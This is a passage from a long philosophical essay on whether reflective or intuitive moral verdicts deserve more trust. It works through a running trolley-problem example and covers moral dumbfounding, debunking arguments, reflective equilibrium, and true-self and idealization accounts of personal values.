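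In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply that agreeing with a reason does not show that one's verdict rests on it. They excluded only participants who had also mentioned the reason in their own words, and in a second study they checked whether people applied it consistently to other situations. Few people passed all these tests, and some of the rest were still dumbfounded. The researchers also object that three of Royzman's four students stopped counting as dumbfounded only after an interviewer urged them to reconsider, which is itself a form of social pressure.

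This is a reasonable criticism of the one-in-53 figure, and Royzman's team accept that people may infer harm from wrongness rather than wrongness from harm. But requiring people to mention a reason unprompted and apply it consistently is demanding. A person can act on a reason she expresses badly, and many people are inconsistent about principles they sincerely hold.

The rates are also lower in later work. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh's team interviewed people and challenged their verdicts on four scenarios. In 17 per cent of responses, people admitted having no reason. The figures were 20 and 16 per cent in two computer-based studies that offered this admission as an answer. *Just wrong?* extends the finding to Chinese, Indian and mainly Middle Eastern and North African samples. In the last two samples, according to Butterfill's *Moral Dumbfounding*, the most dumbfounding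 occurred in the footbridge scenario, where participants refused to push the man but could not answer the case for saving five.

Dumbfounding therefore probably happens to a minority of people. It also fits step 1 poorly, because a skilled lawyer always finds something to say, whereas dumbfounded people look for a reason, fail to find one and admit it. Their verdict does not depend on the arguments they have lost, but they are not deceiving themselves about that. The experiment suggests that reflection sometimes has no effect on a verdict, but it does not show that reflection leads people astray.

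### Reasons for the wrong answer

Evidence that people invent reasons comes from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice a mismatch between what one chose and what one got. In an experiment that Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported in 2012, people filled in a paper survey of their moral opinions, and a hidden trick then reversed some of their answers. When the experimenters asked them to explain their views, many did not notice the change and defended the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

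These people cannot have been reporting the reasons behind their original answers, because they argued for the other side. The result also supports step 2 of the debunking argument, since the same person argued for whichever verdict seemed to be hers on the page. If Mara can defend her second verdict fluently, that alone is poor evidence that the defence is what convinced her.

But the participants were explaining a position they believed they had already taken, and nobody had asked them to work out whether it was right. Some may have had no firm opinion, and others may have seen merit in both sides and trusted the page as a record of which one they had chosen. Mara, by contrast, reached her second verdict after starting from the opposite one and abandoning two explanations of that first verdict when they failed to fit further cases.

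Another experiment suggests that looking for reasons can make a judgment worse even when nobody has tampered with it. In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who rated the jams without doing so. Similarly, students who analysed their reasons when choosing between college courses made choices that fitted expert opinion less well. The usual explanation is that people attend to whatever is easiest to put into words, which may not be what makes a jam good.

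That explanation could apply to the footbridge. It is easier to say that five is more than one than to say what is wrong with using a person, so an hour spent looking for reasons might have led Mara to give the number of deaths too much weight. Yet in Kara-Yakoubian's experiment, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences, so looking for reasons does not necessarily bias people toward consequences.

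The comparison with jam is weak in other respects. Wilson and Schooler could say that analysis made people's judgments worse because they had expert ratings for comparison, but there are no uncontested experts on whether to push the man. A person can also like a jam for no reason, whereas someone who condemns an act normally thinks that something about the act makes it wrong. If she can't find anything that does, she has some reason to doubt her verdict, though it would make no sense to doubt her enjoyment of a jam on the same grounds. Haidt cites the research for a more modest point, that making people search for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes. Mara could guard against this by asking herself again in a month.

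### Is deontology a rationalisation?

In a 2008 essay, Greene applied the suspicion to an entire school of moral philosophy, calling deontology "a kind of moral confabulation". To confabulate is to give a sincere but invented explanation of one's own attitudes. He argues that people feel strongly that certain acts are forbidden or required, cannot tell where these feelings come from, and build theories of rights and duties to make sense of them.

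Greene's example is punishment. Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not this does any good. Greene thinks natural selection made us want punishment for its own sake because punishing had useful effects. It could be true both that we evolved this desire and that wrongdoers really deserve to suffer, but he considers that an unlikely coincidence. He thinks retributivist theories are more probably rationalisations of the desire, though he describes this argument as speculative.

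Königs replies by separating two kinds of debunking argument. One kind undercuts an intuition by showing that it comes from a bad source, as Greene tries to do with personal force. The other kind, which includes the confabulation charge, relies on higher-order evidence, or evidence about whether somebody has weighed the evidence properly. If you learn that a mathematician was drugged when she wrote a proof, you have reason to doubt the proof before reading it. But if you have the proof and can follow it, you should read it. Königs considers it sloppy to dismiss a philosopher's published arguments because he probably rationalises, and thinks debunking arguments of this kind have no place in academic discussion. They show at most that the philosopher has probably misjudged his case, and anyone can check whether he has by examining the case itself. Similarly, a psychological explanation of religious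 feeling would not refute an independent argument for the existence of God.

Quinn, for example, might have found his defence of the doctrine of double effect only because he was looking for a way to condemn pushing the man. But his claim that people should not have to serve purposes they cannot share would be just as true or false if he had reached it with an open mind.

Still, the charge has some value as a warning. Readers who share Quinn's horror at the footbridge case may judge his argument too kindly, and so may their colleagues. Greene's suspicion therefore gives philosophers a reason to look for premises that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion, though it doesn't establish whether there are any.

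### Do consequentialists rationalise too?

A consequentialist might say that nobody would invent her theory to justify her feelings, since it so often requires her to do things she finds repugnant. This is a good reply to the suggestion that she is rationalising her reaction to the footbridge case. But deontologists also accept unwelcome conclusions. Kant notoriously held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is.

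Consequentialists also have feelings that a theory could justify. Someone moved by the suffering of strangers may welcome an argument that suffering is all that matters, so a critic could describe utilitarianism as an elaborate rationalization of sympathy.

Consequentialists can also seem to be rationalising when they discuss awkward cases. Many agree that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to save five others, and explain that the killing would destroy people's trust in hospitals. That may be true, but few of them would wait for evidence of it before condemning the surgeon.

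People can come to want to protect a theory they hold. Haidt describes evidence that people defend beliefs and commitments that are part of their identity. A philosopher who has argued for utilitarianism for thirty years has such a commitment, even if she first adopted the theory against her inclinations.

None of this shows that consequentialists rationalise as much as deontologists do, and there is no good measure of how much either group does it. But each side can accuse the other of rationalising, and neither can win the argument that way. Königs (2022), in *Problems for Moral Debunkers*, concludes more generally that debunking arguments have more sceptical implications than people have realised.

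### Reasoning that changes minds

Joshua May, who with Kumar posed the dilemma for debunkers, defends the view that reasoning is central to moral judgment. In *Defending optimistic rationalism*, a reply to his critics, May (2019) calls his optimism cautious and only of the "glass half full" sort. He also argues that rationalists can accommodate insights that supposedly only theories based on sentiment or desire can explain.

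Much of the case for rationalism depends on counting unconscious inference as reasoning. Most people's verdicts on trolley-style dilemmas fit the doctrine of double effect, but most people cannot give a justification that accounts for those verdicts. A rationalist can say, like defenders of the moral grammar view, that people apply the doctrine unconsciously. If so, people who cannot explain their verdicts may still have reasoned their way to them. This argument defends moral judgment in general more than it defends reflection, which is conscious by definition. Mara's first verdict could have come from good unconscious reasoning, and the reasons she consciously gave later could be mistaken.

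Some evidence suggests that conscious reasoning changes verdicts too. Even in the original dumbfounding study, a few people came round to the experimenter's view of Julie and Mark. Two of the four students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed resolved the conflict in their views once they saw it, one by changing her verdict and the other by changing her principle. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, people changed about one answer in six when they reconsidered. These changes are too rare to support the view that people are impartial judges, but they are hard to explain if people reason only to justify verdicts they have already reached.

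Another defence of reflection is that it gives people reasons that others can check, and this defence applies even if reflection rarely changes minds. Participants who condemned Julie and Mark because of the danger of inbreeding were making a claim about the risk of pregnancy, which the experimenter could answer by pointing to the contraception. He would have had nothing to answer if they had said only that the act seemed wrong. The dumbfounding experiments therefore depend on people being able to show where someone else's reasoning fails, which is also what makes reasoning useful.

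Haidt agrees that reasoning matters in discussion between people, and expects it to have more influence there than in private thought. But he also notes that friends tend to converge whether or not their arguments are good, and that people with strong opposing intuitions may end up further apart than they began. Checking a judgment with someone else works best when that person disagrees, feels free to say so and is not too invested in winning.

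### Which kinds of reflection are suspect?

The evidence counts most against reasons that a person finds alone, after reaching a verdict she has a motive to keep. Someone who thinks alone has nobody to raise the objections she would rather not consider. Someone who already has a verdict can stop searching as soon as she finds an argument for it. And if changing her mind would lose her friends or self-respect, an argument for her verdict will seem better than it is.

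The evidence counts much less against reasoning that could have reached the opposite conclusion and that other people have tried to refute, even if a feeling prompted it. A lawyer who cares only about winning may still produce a sound argument, and a court can discover this by hearing the other side.

Mara's hour falls between the two. She worked alone, but she looked for cases that would count against her first verdict and ended by rejecting it, so she was not simply defending what she already thought. A competing intuition that five deaths are too many could still have driven her reasoning, as could a wish to be someone who follows an argument wherever it leads. Her last step is the most open to this suspicion. She accepted Thomson's distinction between toppling a man and redirecting a trolley but found it "too slight" to matter. She tested her other explanations against new cases, but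 she gave no reason for this judgment, and a deontologist would be right to ask for one.

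## Reflective equilibrium as a compromise

A deontologist who asks Mara why she finds Thomson's distinction too slight is asking how that judgment fits with the rest of what she believes. Many philosophers think people should test all their moral judgments this way, both principles and intuitions. The aim is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgments about cases to each other until they agree. Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he had already advocated essentially the same method without the name (Cath 2016, *Reflective Equilibrium*). Knight calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy in the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*.

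### The procedure

The method runs roughly like this:

1. Collect your moral judgments, both about particular cases and about general matters.
2. Set aside the ones you made in bad conditions. The rest are your considered judgments.
3. Look for principles that fit the considered judgments, explain them and extend them to new cases.
4. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise one or the other.
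5. Continue until nothing conflicts.

No judgment is exempt from step 4. Rawls was confident that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust, but he called even these convictions "provisional fixed points".

Someone who only smooths out a few irregularities in her existing views reaches a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters like what a person is and what morality is for. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version after Rawls, describes it as coherence between considered judgments, principles and background theories. Knight says the pure form is impossibly demanding, because examining arguments suggests new principles, whose arguments must then be examined too. Rawls compared his theory of justice with just a few familiar rivals, and claimed only to have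 moved closer to the ideal.

Daniels adds that a background theory should support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgments the principle already fits. Suppose Mara defends Thomson's view of the footbridge case with a theory of people's rights over their own bodies. If she accepts the theory only because pushing the man seems wrong, she has counted one judgment twice. A consequentialist makes the same mistake if she supports her principle with a theory of impartiality she believes only because of her judgment about the switch case.

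### Which judgments get in?

Rawls wanted considered judgments to be the ones in which our moral capacities are least likely to be distorted. The person judging should therefore be calm and well informed, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also discarded judgments that people make hesitantly or hold with little confidence.

These conditions favour reflection. Mara's immediate verdict on the footbridge may fail them, because she was horrified and had little time to take in the details. Her later verdict meets them more easily, but it could still fail if she wanted to be someone who follows an argument wherever it leads, since she would then have had something to gain by accepting a shocking conclusion. People are often unaware of such motives.

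But a considered judgment can still be intuitive. *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course, points out that none of Rawls's conditions exclude a judgment because of its source. In 1951, Rawls required that a considered judgment not come from consciously applying principles, but he later dropped this requirement. It would have excluded some reflective verdicts and no intuitive ones. So if Mara pictures the footbridge again on a quiet afternoon, and it still strikes her at once that pushing the man is wrong, her verdict is both a considered judgment and an intuition.

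Some philosophers think Rawls excludes too many judgments. Joseph Raz argued that we will probably end up rejecting the judgments we lack confidence in, but that this is no reason to ignore them from the start. Knight imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in them. Rawls's conditions would exclude the judgments that might have corrected the others. David Lewis would have admitted every opinion. He thought that nobody has reached a real equilibrium if her theory disagrees with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". By this standard, Mara, who has concluded that pushing the man is permissible, has not reached equilibrium if she finds herself believing otherwise whenever she stops doing philosophy.

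### Two stable end states

Suppose both of Mara's first verdicts count as considered judgments. She thinks she may turn the trolley but may not push the man. She then considers the principle that a person may kill if this is the only way to prevent a greater number of deaths. This numbers principle fits her verdict on the switch but not the one on the footbridge, so she has to revise something.

She also learns that personal force makes people judge a killing on the footbridge more harshly, and she is confident that using one's muscles makes no moral difference. Together, these beliefs prevent her from resolving the conflict by keeping the numbers principle and adding an exception for killings that involve personal force. If she condemns pushing the man, she must find an objection that also applies to dropping him through a trapdoor. She can still make her beliefs consistent in at least two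 ways.

| | If she drops the footbridge intuition | If she drops the numbers principle |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley | Permissible | Permissible |
| Pushing the man | Permissible | Wrong |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | Permissible | Wrong |
| Personal force | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Her principle | A person may kill to prevent a greater number of deaths | A person may divert a threat towards fewer people, but may not save lives by an act that in itself infringes someone's rights |

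If Mara drops the intuition, she can explain her horror as a response to personal force and stop treating it as evidence that pushing is wrong. She must then consider the surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five others. The numbers principle seems to permit the killing, so if she cannot accept that, she will have to revise her views further.

If she drops the numbers principle, she can adopt something like Thomson's explanation. It also allows her to turn the trolley in the loop case, which a ban on using people as a means would forbid. She can agree that personal force made pushing the man feel worse than dropping him through a trapdoor, and still say that both acts are wrong because both infringe his rights.

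Both sets of beliefs take account of the psychological finding. They differ on whether the difference between diverting a threat and toppling a man matters enough to outweigh a net saving of four lives. Mara made this judgment when she called the difference too slight. By following the method, she can learn that the choice between the two sets depends on this judgment and what else she must accept on either side, but she still has to make the judgment.

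Baumberger and Brun argue that an equilibrium must be stable between a "conservative" pull from the commitments a person started with and a "progressive" pull from the goals of inquiry. The two pulls seem to favour different end states here. Thomson's explanation preserves more of what Mara thought at first, while the numbers principle is simpler, and simplicity is presumably a goal of inquiry. To choose between them on these grounds, she would need to know how many of her initial convictions she should give up for a simpler principle.

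### Singer's objection

Singer has opposed reflective equilibrium since 1974. In a paper that year, which Tersman (2007) quotes in *Fresh Air?*, he suggested that all our particular moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that groups once needed for survival. If so, he argued, we should forget them and start again from axioms as close to self-evident as possible.

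In 2005, Singer objected to the way reflective equilibrium treats judgments as data. Scientific theories have to fit observations because observations usually reveal how things are. People who seek reflective equilibrium give their considered judgments a similar role. But if natural selection explains why we recoil from pushing the man, whether or not pushing him is wrong, then a moral theory gains no support by fitting that reaction. Singer thinks that the correct theory might conflict with all our ordinary moral judgments, and that Rawls's method seems to rule this out. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (Singer 2005), he similarly argues that understanding the role of heuristics, or mental shortcuts, in moral judgment undermines the complaint that utilitarianism clashes with our intuitions.

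Singer also says that a moral theory is not meant to explain why we think as we do. Tersman replies that "explaining a belief" can mean two things. Someone's education may explain why she believes the earth is round, whereas physics explains why it is round. Defenders of reflective equilibrium want moral principles to explain why pushing the man is wrong, if it is, rather than why we believe it is wrong.

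Tersman also denies that we could reject all our ordinary moral judgments. Most people think that if one option is better than another, it is also better than anything worse than that other option. They also think that if one outcome is better than another, we have a reason to prefer it. It is not clear that someone who denied both would have any moral beliefs at all. So Singer can at most ask for a method that lets us reject *some* ordinary judgments, and reflective equilibrium already does. Rawls wanted to exclude judgments that result from distorting influences, and we can add to the list of such influences as psychologists discover them, including evolved emotional reactions if those are a distortion.

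Knight also mentions the option of letting the suspect judgments in and revising them later in light of Singer's theory about their origins. However, by background theories Daniels meant abstract moral theories. As Tersman notes, he did not count purely empirical ones, because he thought that giving them this role would reduce morality to something non-moral. His restriction makes little difference to Mara, since the finding about personal force affects her equilibrium only because she combines it with a moral judgment that personal force is irrelevant.

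### Does the method still rule anything out?

Singer anticipated that defenders might appeal to wide equilibrium and complained that this makes the method "close to vacuous". If people can revise any belief for any reason, it is hard to see what the method rules out.

Tersman answers that reflective equilibrium is a theory about how moral beliefs become justified, not about what is right, so it does not have to exclude any moral theory, and utilitarians can use it too. On Tersman's interpretation, it does conflict with foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have justification that doesn't depend on how they fit with others. It also conflicts with particularism, whose defenders deny that moral beliefs need the support of general principles. But Knight reports that some philosophers consider the method a modest form of foundationalism.

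According to Knight, Scanlon accepts that the charge that reflective equilibrium is empty is largely correct but denies that this is a serious problem. In his view, people who follow the method may not treat any class of judgments as justified from the start, and they may not exclude any class of considered judgments. Singer's advice in 1974 breaks both rules, because he would discard particular judgments and begin from axioms. The method therefore rules out at least one way of proceeding, and Singer's disagreement with Rawls is not merely verbal. Scanlon's second rule also seems to count against Tersman's revised filter, which would exclude some intuitions before they were weighed against anything else.

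Berker argues that we have no reason to doubt an intuition merely because it is emotional or evolved. If he is right, Greene's findings and Singer's evolutionary story would not justify changing the filter. Tersman would change it only if evolved emotional reactions turned out to be a distortion. He thinks people may need empathy to notice whose interests are at stake, and he doubts that emotion in itself makes moral judgment less reliable. He suggests that an emotional reaction might make it harder to question a verdict, much as the word "green" printed in another colour makes it harder to name the colour of the ink. But he bases this on response times from Greene's first study, which McGuire's team later showed were no evidence of such an effect.

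Tersman takes more seriously another version of Singer's argument, which says that we have no positive reason to think intuitions reliable, even if they are not distorted. He compares it with the trial over the murder of Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister. A court convicted a man whom Palme's widow had picked out of a line-up, but an appeal court acquitted him. She had learned beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and he was the only person in the line-up who fitted that description. That knowledge could explain her choice whether or not he was guilty, so her choice was no longer good evidence against him.

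Singer's own premises have similar explanations. In Tersman's example, evolution makes people avoid pain, and they express this by judging that their own pain is bad. They also look for consistency, as they do in every subject. When they find no relevant difference between their pain and anyone else's, they conclude that everyone's pain matters equally. We can explain this conclusion without assuming that it is true. Singer cannot defend it merely by saying that people reasoned their way to it, because a clever person who believes in angels can also reason about how many of them can dance on the point of a needle. Tersman concludes that this version of the argument, if taken seriously, threatens every method of justifying moral beliefs.

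In his lecture page *Conclusion*, Butterfill uses Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems to support a narrower claim, that anyone who wants moral knowledge should avoid Rawls's method. If that is right, neither of Mara's end states gives her moral knowledge. But Butterfill's claim depends on the dual-process theory, which Greene has since partly revised.

### Different people, different equilibria

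Two people could follow the method conscientiously and reach verdicts in different columns of the table. Rawls accepted that there may be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect which principles that person accepts. Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and adopted a third position, still condemning pushing the man but no longer allowing the bystander to turn the trolley. Knight cites a reconstruction of Thomson's later argument as an exercise in reflective equilibrium.

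Critics say that if conflicting views can all be in equilibrium, justification is relative to the person. Scanlon replies that Mara does not have to consider someone else's principles justified just because he reached them carefully. The two of them can go back to where they diverged and ask whether either now thinks they made a mistake there. They may have started with different judgments, considered different principles, or revised different beliefs when they found a conflict. If Mara did this with someone who had rejected the numbers principle, they would probably find that they disagree about how much Thomson's distinction matters.

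If two people hold conflicting views and both remain satisfied with their choices, Scanlon would say that their views can be equally justified. He calls this pluralism rather than relativism, because the judgment that two views are equally justified can be as objective as the judgment that one is better justified. That may be right, but it is little help to someone on the footbridge, who has to either push the man or leave him alone.

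Some differences between equilibria have a less defensible cause, the order in which people consider cases. If Mara had read the footbridge case first, she would have been more likely to condemn turning the trolley, and might have ended closer to Thomson's later view. Knight suggests that people who know about order effects can compensate for them. Mara could go through the cases again in reverse and distrust any verdict that changes. This is more promising than thinking harder, which did not reduce order effects among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied.

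### Coherent error

Even if everyone reached the same equilibrium, they might all be wrong. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people start out confident in are credible. Tersman compares a moral theory based on unreliable judgments to an account of someone's childhood based on memories that come from wishful thinking. Making the account more coherent would not make it more likely to be true.

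Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed this objection in a 2010 paper, "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?". In the example Knight takes from them, someone judges that killing people at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions concern only how a person judges, so if this person is calm, informed, disinterested and confident, the judgment counts as considered. It could survive into equilibrium if the person's other beliefs fit it.

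Most defenders of the method reject the obvious remedy of admitting only judgments that are already justified, because they think the process is supposed to determine which judgments those are. Knight replies instead that the objection neglects the process, since a person who has tested his views against many principles and arguments usually has a more credible position than someone who has not. A few people may start with beliefs so unreasonable that the process cannot help them, but we do not blame scientific procedure when a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism reaches bad conclusions.

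The comparison with science is only partly convincing. Other scientists can show the creationist fossils whose age does not depend on anyone's opinion, but we can offer the person who believes in random killing only moral arguments, and he may reject their premises. If Tersman is right that even our most careful moral judgments might have debunking explanations, we cannot assume that our position is much better than his.

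Baumberger and Brun offer a stronger reply. They think coherence is insufficient, and that enough of a person's final commitments must also have some credibility that does not come from fitting with the others. This could exclude the random killer's equilibrium, but only if we can say which commitments have such credibility. Huemer and Railton tried to answer that question without appealing to equilibrium. If one of their answers succeeds, it does much to guard against error, but if neither does, requiring commitments to have independent credibility will not give it to them.

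Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) use a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* to argue that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve the commitments. This somewhat supports Knight's emphasis on the process. But a formal model cannot by itself show that the improved commitments are closer to the moral truth, which is what Brandt doubted.

The objection also assumes that a coherent person can miss the truth. On the constructivist theory that Street describes, a person's reasons depend on what would survive in her own reflective equilibrium. A fully coherent supporter of random killing would then not be mistaken about his reasons, though constructivists can say that hardly any real person has values like his.

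### An intuition debunked in part

Mara's footbridge intuition probably has some value as evidence, but it isn't good evidence as it stands. Personal force may explain only part of her horror. Reflective equilibrium has no rule for how much weight to give such an intuition, and the two ways of accommodating debunking evidence treat it very differently.

If Mara changes the filter to exclude every verdict that personal force has influenced, she excludes the whole intuition, including any part that was a response to the fact that the man has not agreed to die. She might then accept the numbers principle only because she had removed the intuition that conflicted with it, even though the finding about personal force gave her no reason to ignore his lack of consent.

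If she accepts the intuition as a starting point and then revises it, she can discount it by degrees. One sensible way is to remove the suspect feature and judge the case again. She can imagine dropping the man through the trapdoor instead of pushing him, ask herself calmly whether that is wrong, and notice how sure she is. If it seems fine, her original intuition should carry little weight. If it seems almost as bad as pushing him, she should keep most of her confidence that pushing is wrong, unless she finds another reason to doubt it.

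In the speedboat version of the personal-force study, about two-fifths of the disapproval remained when there was no personal force, measured by how far the average rating fell below "permissible". Mara can't apply this fraction to her own reaction, because it comes from other people's average ratings, and the strength of someone's disapproval is not the same as its value as evidence. But it illustrates how a debunking explanation can account for much of a reaction and still leave a part that needs an answer.

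Mara still has to weigh whatever remains of her intuition against the numbers principle. The debunking evidence doesn't help her with this, because neither throwing the switch nor opening the trapdoor involves personal force. The method therefore organises her conflict without settling it. She began with a horror of shoving someone to his death, and now has to decide how much it matters whether she diverts a threat or drops a man in front of it. She can test her answer on a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient by remote control to save five others with his organs. If she still thinks the surgeon must not do it, and not merely because people would stop trusting hospitals, she has some reason to think that Thomson's distinction was not too slight after all.

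## Which verdict is the person's own?

Even if Mara never finds out which of her verdicts is better evidence about right and wrong, she can still ask which one expresses what she values. This is the question of personal authority. It is tempting to answer it by taking a debunking argument one step further:

1. An off-track process explains Mara's horror at pushing the man.
2. So her horror is not good evidence that pushing him is wrong.
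3. So her horror does not express what she values.

Step 2 assumes that there is an independent moral truth that her horror could fail to track. Even if there is one, step 3 does not follow. An evolutionary explanation of Mara's attachment to her brother would not show that the attachment isn't hers, and the same goes for her horror. A debunking explanation assumes that the person has the attitude it explains. Singer's explanation of why we recoil from close-range violence, for example, assumes that we do recoil from it.

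Some origins do seem to make an attitude less a person's own. If a hypnotist had implanted Mara's horror last night, we would hesitate to count it among her values. But we would hesitate just as much if the hypnotist were an infallible judge of ethics who implanted only correct attitudes. Although her horror would then come from a process that tracks the truth, it would still seem to be his doing rather than hers.

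Learning where an attitude came from can also lead a person to give it up. Suppose Mara avoids a shop because a friend told her that the owner cheats his staff. If she learns that the friend invented the story, she will probably start shopping there again, because she was avoiding it for the staff's sake. Her horror at pushing the man does not seem to depend on a false story. After reading about personal force, she might still decide that she does not want the horror to guide her. Whether that would make it any less hers depends on what makes an attitude a person's own.

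### Endorsing a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, and that they make some desires more their own by siding with them. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. The addict has sided with his desire to abstain, so if he takes the drug anyway, he gives in to a force that is not his own.

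Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, describe two similar accounts of valuing something. According to David Lewis, a person values something only if she wants to want it, and according to Michael Smith, only if she believes it is good. For example, a frustrated parent may want both to treat her child fairly and to scream at him. When she reflects, she approves only of the first desire, so she values fairness but not screaming.

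This seems to favour Mara's second verdict, since she reached it by reflecting. But she might conclude that pushing the man is permissible and still be glad that she finds it horrifying, perhaps because she would not trust a neighbour who could do it calmly. By Frankfurt's test, her horror would then be her own. To apply the test, we need to know how she regards her horror as well as what she concluded about the footbridge.

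Another difficulty is that a second-order desire, a desire about another desire, is still only a desire. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Smith has argued that philosophers who derive reasons from desires have no rationale for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger. An addict's craving and his wish to be rid of it are both his desires, so something more has to explain why only the wish represents him.

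### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known counterexample to views like Frankfurt's comes from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn, a white boy from the slave-owning South, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways question him, he cannot go through with it and tells them the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

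Jonathan Bennett used Huck Finn's story in 1974 to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality that a person sincerely accepts. By Frankfurt's test, Huck's sympathy for Jim seems to resemble the addict's craving, while his respect for slave-owners' property is truly his own. Many readers find this absurd. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he has no principle that requires it. She and Timothy Schroeder hold that a person deserves more credit for a good act the better its motives fit the rest of his personality, whether or not he endorses them.

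The example does not show that feelings always reveal the real person. Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who praised SS men for hardening themselves against pity. If pity revealed the real Himmler, his murderous principles would not have been his own, and we would blame him far too little for them.

Arpaly and Schroeder's idea suggests looking at how Mara's horror connects with other things she cares about. If she would also refuse to kill the surgeon's patient by remote control, and hates to see people trick others into taking risks, her horror is part of a broad concern for consent. If it disappears when a trapdoor replaces the push, it is more isolated. But her concern for the five workmen may be equally well connected, in which case both verdicts would express her values.

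### An improved self

Idealization theories identify a person's values, or what is good for her, with what she would want under improved conditions rather than what she wants now. Sobel gives examples of why actual desires seem inadequate. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. Someone else may not want pineapple because he has never tasted it, although he would love it. If these people were better informed, they would want what suits them.

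David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that value depends on desires should improve the desires first. Sobel explains the objection using Enoch's analogy of a watch. We charge a watch's batteries because we want it to show the right time, and the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and charging the batteries would be pointless. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear what improved desires would get right. Enoch concludes that those who ground value in desires face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but this leads to hopeless results in cases like the doomed marriage. Idealized desires give better results, but the only good reasons for appealing to them assume that there is a truth about value that does not depend on desires.

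Sobel replies that idealization has the simpler purpose of making sure that the person understands what she is choosing. He compares it to a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They want her preference to be a response to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand, and they can want this without believing that one flavour is really the best. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose idealization to rig the results, because it is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

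This is a good answer for cases like pineapple and the marriage, and part of it applies to Mara. She could judge the trolley cases in several orders, as the taster does with ice cream. But misinformation does not explain her conflict, because she already understands from the story that the man will die and the five will live. If she knows exactly what she would be doing and is still torn, Sobel's rationale gives her no further improvement to make. His article is also about what is good for a person. He thinks his reply extends to reasons for action, but a value such as not using people need not concern Mara's own good.

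### Too many improved selves

Other critics doubt that there is one ideal Mara to consult. Suppose she spent years learning everything relevant from the families of accident victims and from people whom doctors had experimented on without their consent. If she met the families first, she might see objections to pushing the man as squeamishness. If she met the experimental subjects first, she might see the same objections as the foundation of decency and interpret everything she learned later in that light. Both versions of her would end up with the same information, so if there is no independent moral truth, they could not settle their disagreement by finding a fact that one of them had missed.

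Mara's ideal selves might not understand each other. One informed version of her gives most of her time and money to strangers and rarely sees her brother. Another abandons her career to look after him. Both developed from concerns Mara has now, but the first considers the second sentimental, and the second thinks the first has become cold. They share no standard for deciding which has improved.

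A defender might try to specify the correct procedure for idealizing. If Mara's present attitudes determine the procedure, her opinions about how to reflect get more authority than her opinions about pushing people, and it is hard to see why. She also could not be mistaken about the procedure, yet she might favour one that values consistency above everything and then recoil when it led her to kill the man. If her ideal self determines the procedure, the account is circular, because we need the procedure to find out who her ideal self is. Requiring the ideal self to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, since a thoroughly brainwashed person would probably approve of the brainwashing too.

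Defenders of idealization can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to similar results, or accept that the idea is vague but still has clear cases, just as some people are clearly tall even though nobody can say exactly where tallness begins. If almost every informed version of Mara would refuse to kill the man for fun, we can be confident that doing so is against her values. Idealization is therefore useful for eliminating mistakes that nearly all her improved selves would recognise, but much less so where they disagree. Her two stable end states in reflective equilibrium suggest that they might disagree about the footbridge.

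Some philosophers conclude that the actual person has to decide which of her possible selves to listen to. On the usual view, the wishes of a hypothetical person already fix Mara's values, and she only has to discover them. If no hypothetical person has that authority, her decision about the footbridge is partly a decision about what sort of person to be. One worry is that this leaves the final decision to the same imperfect self that idealization was supposed to correct. But someone has to make the choice, and she can first correct the mistakes she knows about.

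### Who people think you really are

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people decide which of someone's attitudes are really his own. They use the term "true self" for the part of someone that people think makes him who he is deep down. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman's *The True Self* treats this as a popular idea and sets aside the question of whether anyone has a true self.

In a study that Newman and colleagues describe, Knobe and Erica Roedder told some participants about a man who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn towards discrimination and acts on it. Other participants read the reverse, in which a man believes in discrimination but sometimes feels drawn towards equality, a case loosely based on Huckleberry Finn. Both men wish they could stop feeling this pull. By Frankfurt's test, neither man values what he feels drawn to. But participants tended to say that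 the second man valued equality but that the first did not value discrimination.

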